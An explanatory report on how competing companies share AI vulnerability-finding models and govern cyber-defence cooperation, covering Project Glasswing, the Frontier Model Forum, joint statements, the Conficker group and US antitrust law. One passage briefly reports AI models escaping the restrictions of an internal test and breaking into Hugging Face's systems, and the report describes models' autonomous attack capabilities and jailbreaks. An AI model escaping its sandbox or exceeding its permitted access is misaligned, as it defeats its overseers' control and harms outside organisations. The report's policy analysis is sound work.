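# How rival companies coordinate on AI cyber risk and govern shared defensive tools

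## Why rival companies pool AI tools for cyber defence

Since April 2026, rival companies have shared access to AI models that find software security flaws, so that they can fix their systems before attackers get similarly capable models. The main arrangement is Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 around its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Among them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell rival cloud services, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell rival security products, and Google builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a similar scheme called Daybreak.

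Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic did not train it specially for security work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of the project, attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Such a model is a shared defensive tool when several organisations may use it to protect systems but the public cannot have it in that form. The provider is the company that built the model and decides who gets it, and a restricted access programme is the scheme under which the provider admits vetted users.

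### The life of a flaw

Lintel is a fictional open-source program that unpacks compressed files. Anyone may read and reuse its code, which is used in a bank's document portal, a web browser and two rival cloud services. Every compressed file starts with a number giving the length of its contents, and Lintel uses that number without checking it when it copies the contents into memory. A false number makes Lintel write past the space it has reserved and overwrite whatever the program keeps in adjacent memory. An attacker who prepares the file carefully can use this flaw to run their own instructions in the program.

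Lintel's misplaced trust is a vulnerability, or flaw, a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. The prepared file is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Flaws can go unnoticed for years. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, and that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

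An engineer at one of the cloud companies finds a flaw by running a model on Lintel's code. According to Mosk, the model works through the code, identifies where it might break, tests each possibility and reports what it finds, with a working exploit. The engineer then triages the finding, which means checking whether it is real, new and serious, and ranking it for repair. Anthropic described its own process in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its staff or an outside security firm reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and check for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, who in Lintel's case are two unpaid people.

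The engineer writes privately to the two volunteers. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes the flaw only after a patch (the repaired code) or an agreed deadline. Anthropic gives the industry convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. The volunteers triage the report again, add a line that checks the stated length against the real one, and release a new version. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average.

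Lintel's users are still exposed at that point. The bank has to notice the new version, test it and install it everywhere. The median time to full patching was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek, citing the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Meanwhile, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the changed lines tend to reveal the flaw. Holding back the written details for 45 days therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can read the code. Security researchers use the term n-day for a flaw that the maker has fixed but that stays open on every machine without the update.

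In September 2026 the security company GreyNoise described an attacker who used AI to break into at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a print-management program, at 395 organisations in 48 countries. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the attacker started work four days after PaperCut's security advisory and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later.

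By those figures, if Lintel's maintainers release the patch on day 14 and the bank takes the median time to install it, the bank finishes on day 57. An attacker as quick as the one in the PaperCut case would arrive on day 18, leaving the bank open to attack for 39 days. The figures come from different datasets, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Not all flaws follow this pattern. The PaperCut attacker gained control of the central administrator account at only 12 identified organisations, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt.

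### The race to find it first

Lintel's users are worse off if an attacker finds the flaw before the engineer does. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix ready. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw previously unknown to the developers, so most of the "thousands" of zero-days in its April announcement are not known to have been used in attacks. Even after someone detects a zero-day attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites.

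Defenders and attackers are therefore searching the same code for the same mistakes, so a model that helps one side can help the other. Such a model is called dual-use. For example, the exploit that convinces Lintel's maintainers that the flaw is real would also let an attacker into the bank's portal.

Mosk points out that finding a flaw has defensive value only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Disclosure also informs attackers, and earlier research that he cites found that attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude once it is public. If no attacker would ever have noticed Lintel's mistake, the repair protects nobody and endangers everyone who installs it late. The case for searching hard depends on the chance that attackers will find the same flaws, which grows as their models improve.

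Attackers were gaining speed before Mythos Preview existed. Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means exploitation typically began before a patch was out. AI does not explain much of that fall. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote in March 2026 that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

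### What changed in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before its deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise, one of which is "capture the flag", where a model must exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture the flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

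Those tasks test skills in isolation, but a real intrusion combines many of them. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

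The test favoured the attacker because the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation centred on industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary IT part.

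AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The same post provides stronger evidence by measuring the length of task, in human experts' working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, which puts it at the limit of what the test can measure.

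The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, agrees that models can now do complex security work alone but denies that their performance reflects a sudden jump. AISI is unsure whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Defenders have reason to hurry either way, because other models follow. AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them without permission, were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills.

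By September, OpenAI had for the first time placed one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, in the "critical" cyber category of its safety framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the category covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's April test had left open whether a model could do this.

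Attackers were adopting AI over the same months. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first attacker the company had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. In November Google described exploit_agent, software that ran round the clock, compared website programs before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them against sites still on the old version. Eurasia Review cautions that Google did not show that all of the software's exploits worked. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so keeping Mythos Preview private could not have prevented that campaign. A head start with a restricted model probably helps most with flaws that nobody has found yet, and much less with flaws whose patches users are slow to install.

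### Why competitors cooperate, and why some may not

Rival companies run much of the same software. Most of the world's servers run the Linux kernel, in which Mythos Preview found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. When a cloud company fixes Linux to protect itself, its competitors benefit too.

Security failures at one company can also harm others. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The attacker could then have put up a convincing copy of a bank's site, and the bank's customers would have suffered from a mistake in code the bank did not write. Mosk cites studies that trace the damage from cyberattacks through supply chains and the payment system. A company with excellent security can still lose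 money when a supplier or a rival bank goes down.

Companies that share a tool can all benefit from a repair that none of them will pay for. Suppose ten companies use Lintel, finding and repairing its flaw costs $100,000, and each company expects to lose $30,000 if nobody does it. The repair would prevent $300,000 in expected losses, but no single company will spend $100,000 to save $30,000, so the flaw stays. If each company's expected loss were $150,000 instead, any of them would gain by paying alone but would gain more if another paid, so each would have a reason to wait. Economists call this free riding, and the delay gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

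If a shared model cuts the cost of finding and repairing the flaw to $20,000, one company will pay for the work itself even in the first case. Anthropic moved to lower such costs by committing up to $100 million in usage credits. But cheaper searching leaves more repair work for Lintel's two volunteers, who have no budget and bear none of the ten companies' losses. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which is meant to help with repairs.

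The provider could make contribution a condition of access to the model, although it cannot stop a free rider from installing the repaired Lintel. Under Project Glasswing's published terms, partners share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", so a partner could use the credits on its own products and keep its methods to itself. Its customers would still benefit from the repairs, but its competitors would learn little.

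These arrangements are voluntary in the sense that no law compels a company to join, and a member takes on the duties it accepts by agreement with the provider. Companies can still face pressure to join. The chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about Mythos Preview's risks, and a bank that is then offered access weighs the offer with that warning in mind.

The provider's own restraint is largely voluntary too. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration when it slowed Astra's release in August. Axios also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause the training of models that outgrew its ability to control them. A member that relies on a provider's promises should check whether they appear in a contract or only in a policy that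 the provider can rewrite.

### Timeline, 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing and gives Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- **22 May:** Anthropic reports that it and about 50 partners have found over ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
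- **7 August:** OpenAI states in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.
- **10 August:** OpenAI adds two access tiers for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).
- **3 September:** OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra, with a limited set of Daybreak organisations first in line.
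- **6 October:** Anthropic opens an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers and assigns Glasswing members to one of them.
- **Mid-November:** Google publishes its findings on exploit_agent.

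## Choosing a form for the group

Companies that want to cooperate on AI cyber risk can choose among at least four forms. An AI provider can run a programme around its own model, as Anthropic does with Project Glasswing. Competitors can set up a standing membership body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, or sign a joint statement. The people able to stop one attack can form a temporary working group, as they did in 2009 against the Conficker computer worm. Microsoft has taken part in all four.

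The forms differ in who convenes the group, who makes decisions, what members owe one another, what they receive and what happens to a member that breaks its commitments. Before a company tells a rival where its own systems are weak, it will want to know what stops the rival from misusing the information or giving nothing in return.

### A provider with partners around it

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing and chose its members. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole group, or about $2 million each if divided evenly.

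Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. They can buy access from Anthropic or from three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through their cloud services. Of Anthropic's $4 million donation to open-source security, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation, also a partner, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

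Anthropic's launch announcement calls members "partners" but gives them no vote or board through which to influence how the project runs. Its only provision for dealings between members is a loose undertaking to share what they can. Anthropic reported in June that members were sharing with one another, but gave no figures. In the launch announcement, JPMorganChase was careful to stress its independence. Pat Opet, the bank's head of information security, described the project as a chance to evaluate the tools "on our own terms" and promised that the bank would take an independent approach to deciding what to do next.

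A Glasswing member is bound by its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat an organisation in a trusted-access programme as a customer. Anthropic may suspend, change or end the programme, or one customer's access to it, and the programme's own terms determine how much warning the customer gets, if any. On the public evidence, Glasswing is a set of separate contracts with one supplier, and its members have no duties to each other. The agreements that individual partners signed may contain duties that Anthropic has not described.

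A dispute over secrecy in May 2026 showed how such a group makes its rules. Partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they were nervous about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Anthropic wrote it into its agreements to supply the model. According to Quartz (2026), partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. If so, an engineer who used Mythos Preview to find the flaw in Lintel, the fictional program from the previous section, could not have freely warned a bank outside Glasswing that ran the same code.

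Anthropic then told partners that they could share findings, tools and code with outsiders at their discretion, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms. Babu's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* lists other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press among the permitted recipients. The following week Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

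Partners have influence, since they got the confidentiality they asked for. But Anthropic wrote the rule and later relaxed it, and the new version permits sharing but doesn't require it. Anthropic again set the terms in October, when it announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of a programme that any qualifying security team can apply to.

Members have little power over Anthropic in return. They can stop using the model, complain in public or point to a published promise. Such promises have some force. Anthropic promised at launch to report on the project within 90 days, and it did so after 45. It also promised recommendations on how security practice should change, but set no date for them.

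The main advantage of this form is speed. Many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. A committee of twelve companies, several of them direct competitors, would have had to agree on who else to admit before anyone scanned any code. Anthropic has nonetheless suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to host the work.

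### A standing membership body

Unlike Glasswing, the Frontier Model Forum belongs to its members. AI developers launched the non-profit in July 2023, and it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one executive from each. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. A bank or a maintainer of open-source software could not meet the first condition.

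In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in AI models. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
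- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share the identity of a likely attacker, for example, or the technical traces of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or with offensive cyberattacks.

The first category leaves out flaws in ordinary software, so the agreement would not cover Lintel's mistake. A group that wants to fix the world's software therefore cannot copy this agreement as it stands. The agreement would cover a trick that got one company's model to write an exploit for Lintel. The other five companies would want to know about it, because the same trick might work on their models.

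The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's descriptions of it don't require members to share any particular item. The duties it imposes fall on the company that receives information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of that information, all limited to safety and security, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and repairing the company's own systems. If OpenAI told Google about a jailbreak, Google could use the report to protect its own model but not to improve a product in unrelated ways.

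This arrangement makes sense for rivals. The Forum argues that companies stop sharing information once they fear it will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss, and limits on use directly address the fear of competitive loss. But they don't stop a member from receiving information without sharing any. The condition that members intend to contribute may keep some free riders from joining. After that, the main safeguard is probably the group's small size, since five companies can easily notice when the sixth shares nothing.

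The Forum also warns against using one channel for information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, and everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage. If telling a rival about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would tell their rivals less.

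In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests to models. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has not said how many items were shared or described any specific fix. The most specific example dates from the 2025 announcement, when the Forum arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

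Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would spread it. But a yearly total and the typical time between a report and a fix would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an exchange is busy or nearly idle.

The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. This is only roughly comparable with Glasswing's $100 million, which is in credits at Anthropic's own prices rather than cash, but a body of the Forum's size could not pay for its members to scan their code. It can offer continuity. When the institute managing a $12 million AI safety research fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund, and by November it had awarded more than $5.2 million in grants. The Forum now plans to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members.

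### A joint statement

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. Its signatories included rivals such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Visa and Mastercard, according to the Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

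The letter rests on three principles: existing security practice will not be enough, more defenders should have AI with cyber skills, and the response must be collective and global. The signatories then address four groups. They ask every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and verify the fixes. If patching a system would interrupt an essential service, its owner should protect it in other ways. Security companies and their technology partners should continuously test defences against frontier models and help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools.

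The signatories think governments should coordinate defence across borders, fund it where essential services lack staff or money, and expand trusted access programmes faster. They also think frontier AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on help, and should share tools and threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

Counts of the signatories differ. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, put the number at more than 100 companies the day after publication, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* at over 120, and TechInformed at more than 150 organisations. This is probably because the list grew, since OpenAI's page let other organisations apply to sign, subject to approval. That approval is the only membership decision. Signatories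 are named on a public list but do not get access to any model.

As TechInformed points out, the letter contains no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money, and does not specify which signatories will provide the funding and help it calls for. The signatories propose good measures of progress for security companies, such as how many organisations are protected and how quickly defenders contain attacks, but they give no starting figures and do not say who would do the measuring. A company could sign the letter and remain in good standing without changing anything. Some signatories used the occasion to promote existing products. 1Password, which makes password software, for example, pointed to its existing integrations with AI products.

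OpenAI had its own reasons to want the subject discussed in general terms. A day earlier, it had published its full technical report on a July incident in which its models got around the restrictions of an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face signed the letter anyway, which suggests the letter's appeal went beyond OpenAI's interests.

A letter can have effects even if it imposes no obligations. The National Law Review suggests that the letter may signal a change in what counts as "reasonable safeguards", the standard often used to judge a company after a breach. If so, a customer suing a hacked company could cite the letter as evidence that the industry knew of the danger. That would put pressure on all companies, including those that hadn't signed.

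US trade associations had made a similar appeal in May, addressed to the federal government. They represent industries including chemicals, community banking, software, healthcare and electrical manufacturing. *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026) reports that they wanted the government to work with AI companies on voluntary practices for developing, testing and deploying advanced systems. They also asked for a stronger Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, the shared catalogue of known flaws, to handle the number AI would find, and for consistent deadlines, definitions and formats in the rules for reporting incidents. In return, they offered technical expertise and said they were willing to attend meetings.

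The associations' requests are easier to check than those in the August letter because they are addressed only to federal agencies, which will either adopt one reporting format or keep several. But an association's signature does not commit its members to anything, so community banks do not have to patch their servers when the Independent Community Bankers of America signs.

A statement can grow into something more durable. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has a secretariat and publishes a report every year. Its signatories promise not to knowingly undermine the security of the online environment, which is specific enough that an outsider could accuse a signatory of breaking the promise. But in the *Year 8 Report*, the secretariat still describes moving "beyond high-level principles" as work ahead.

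### A temporary working group

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to control the machines that contacted it. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, so defenders could calculate the addresses in advance and register or block them.

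No single company could register all the addresses that the Conficker worm would try, because different organisations control .com, .org, .biz and the other address endings. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 members, describes how the group formed. In late January 2009 the security organisation Shadowserver set up an email list, and Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran .biz, for help. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, agreed for the first time to waive its registration fees. The core members met at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. By 12 February, fifteen days after the email list began, the group had registered every address that Conficker would try over the next ten days.

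The Conficker group's members included the competing anti-virus companies Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky, Sophos and Trend Micro. About a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the main decisions by consensus. A Microsoft employee led them at first and a Neustar executive later, but neither could give orders. Members told the Rendon Group that this kept the coalition together, since no company had to fear that a rival would overrule it. The Tech Accord's secretariat is much more pessimistic about consensus at the United Nations, where it expects a new cybersecurity body to produce only what the least willing state will accept. The difference is probably in the task, since everyone in the Conficker group wanted the same addresses blocked by the same morning.

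The group also had to decide who would hold its data. Infected computers revealed their location when they contacted a blocked address, which was useful to researchers, to criminals looking for vulnerable machines and to companies that sold clean-up services. The members stored the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which they regarded as mostly neutral, and made agreements on access to it. Some companies restricted how others could use the data they contributed.

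A new version of the worm then raised the daily list to 50,000 addresses from 1 April, using the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare, but it blocked every address on the day. By then its email list had at least 300 members, too many to make decisions, and some suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams for analysis, registration, data, clean-up and publicity. In later interviews, nearly all members questioned thought the split was necessary and largely successful, and one recommendation was to do it sooner.

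The failures are just as useful to anyone planning such a group. In March members overlooked a few addresses, and some infected computers fetched the new version through them. Most members were volunteers with full-time jobs and had little time to check the lists twice. One of them explained that nobody could be made to do a task "because they'd quit". Members called the cleanup of infected machines a complete failure, and at least five million were still infected when the Rendon Group wrote.

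The group also never decided when to stop. Members raised the question in February 2009, and more than a year later they were still blocking addresses and were tired of it. One member thought that Zeus, another piece of malicious software, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

Nearly everyone interviewed counted it as a success that Conficker's author never gained control of the infected machines. But they were judging their own work, and nobody ever identified the author or learned what the author had planned. In April 2009 the author sent out another version through direct connections between infected computers, so blocking addresses could not stop it. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) gives a second account, but ICANN also took part. The evidence that rivals can organise within weeks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they averted a disaster.

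The core members, who helped write the study's recommendations, wanted a formal way of making decisions, rules on data from the start, and two or three paid staff to keep track of the volunteers' work. Most did not want a permanent organisation because they thought the next threat would need different people. But the group had formed quickly because its founders already knew one another, and one member estimated that 80 to 90% of the people would be the same in any similar effort. One researcher who joined late said that at first "nobody invited us". A temporary group relies on friendships and mailing lists that somebody has kept going between emergencies, which is a good reason to have a permanent body as well.

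A group of volunteers that assembles for each problem would work well against a worm spreading through Lintel, when cloud companies, browser makers and banks all had to block the same file on the same day. But it couldn't keep up with the steady flow of flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in their first weeks, too many for volunteers to assemble for each one.

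### Matching the form to the task

| Task | Suitable form | Who decides | What a member risks by breaking its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give many organisations a restricted model to search their own code | A provider's programme, such as Project Glasswing | The provider | Loss of access |
| Exchange sensitive findings about AI models for years | A membership body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | The member firms, through a board | The distrust of rivals it must keep dealing with |
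| Ask governments for money or rules, and raise public expectations | A joint statement, such as the letters of May and August 2026 | Whoever drafts the text; others sign or decline | Embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| Stop one attack that many companies must block at once | A temporary working group, such as the one against Conficker | A small core, by consensus | Exclusion from this group and probably the next |

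None of these forms gives anyone authority over the organisations that have to install repairs. A group that finds flaws faster than their owners can fix them needs a separate plan for the repairs.

A group may exist only on paper if nobody can name the person who would act on a warning that arrived tonight, or if its promises lack a giver, amount or date, like the "significant funding" in the August letter. Other bad signs are that members report only things they were already doing or selling, or that the group has published no count of anything after a year. The Forum shows that last sign, although its members may well be exchanging a great deal in private.

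A group can be useful even if it has few formal rules. The Conficker group had no contracts between its members and no formal goals, yet people checked its lists every day. A company considering joining a group can ask an existing member what it last received from a competitor and what it changed as a result.

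## Making cooperation between competitors lawful

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree on, whatever form their group takes. The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two tests that courts use to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

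Some agreements between rivals are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output. Courts sometimes treat a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, the same way. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

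Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would face the same objection. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favourably if they funded safety research together but set their own timelines.

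### Why security warnings are different

The 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* explains how the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, judge warnings between competitors. The agencies consider why companies share information, what it contains and whether sharing it is likely to harm competition. An attacker's internet address helps a rival block an attack without revealing the sender's future prices. A company that knows its rival's future prices, output or business plans can match them instead of competing.

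The agencies had reviewed only one such arrangement. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit serving the energy industry, asked the Justice Department about a plan to exchange good practice and information on vulnerabilities. The department had no objection, because participants would discuss only physical and cyber security, not prices, purchasing or future product innovation, and would not recommend any vendor.

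Those conditions are awkward for a group built around AI. Members of Project Glasswing would want to know whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model finds more flaws, and a frank answer comes close to recommending a vendor. An AI developer may also need to warn others about the danger posed by its own next product.

The 2014 statement describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law, so it does not bind courts, state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew the general guidelines it was based on. But in September 2026, Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to the statement when he invited AI companies to bring him their concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

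### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection because courts have to apply it. It covers two kinds of information, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). One kind, a "cyber threat indicator", is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or the harm from an incident. Information about the flaw in the fictional program Lintel would qualify, as would the prepared file that exploits it.

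A "defensive measure" detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. One example would be a rule that blocks compressed files with a false length. The definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into another party's system without consent, so a company cannot rely on the Act to hack an attacker in return.

The U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* contains the antitrust exemption. Under it, competitors can exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law. A separate section, *Protection from liability*, requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, but it does not mention the help competitors give one another. An engineer who repairs a rival's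 servers is therefore protected from an antitrust claim, but probably not from a claim that the repair caused an outage.

Before sending an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use a tool that does so. The sender and recipient must both protect the indicators they hold, and the recipient must obey any lawful limits the sender sets on using them.

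The Act does not override contracts, so it would not have released Glasswing partners from their original confidentiality terms. It also does not solve free riding, because a company that shares gains no right to receive anything in return.

The Act does not require a company to do anything about a warning it receives. But it protects the company only for receiving the warning. If a bank reads a warning about Lintel, does nothing and loses its customers' data, the customers can probably still sue the bank for neglect.

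The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "future competitive planning". The last item matters most to AI developers because it probably includes product launch dates.

### Whether the Act is still in force

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress extended the Act.

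The Act has already lapsed twice. It first expired at the end of September 2025, leaving companies without its protection until Congress restored it on 12 November. That renewal, described in Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025), lasted only until 30 January 2026. After a second gap of a few days, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), this extension was retroactive to the original expiry, though companies that kept sharing during the first gap could not have known that it would be.

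Lawyers at WilmerHale estimated that a lapse could cut information sharing by as much as 80%, as Joshi (2025) reported in *Key US cyber law expires, and other cybersecurity news*. A count of what companies shared in October 2025 would be better evidence than this forecast.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's leader began the procedure for a combined funding package on 3 December, while its text was still being negotiated. The package may include the defence bill.

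A group should decide before 11 December what it will do if the Act lapses again. Most technical sharing would remain lawful, because the 2014 statement has no expiry date and the energy institute's plan passed review 15 years before the Act. But members would lose the exemption and the promise of quick dismissal for anything they shared after the lapse. A cautious group could keep sending attack signatures and have a lawyer check anything less routine.

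### Joint research and the request for a waiver

A third US law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers companies that do research together. Two AI developers could use it for a joint project on detecting jailbreaks. Courts must judge such a project under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount.

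The law's definition of a joint venture excludes exchanges of price or marketing information that the project doesn't need, and generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The law would therefore cover two companies building a test together, but not an agreement that neither will train a larger model until the test is ready.

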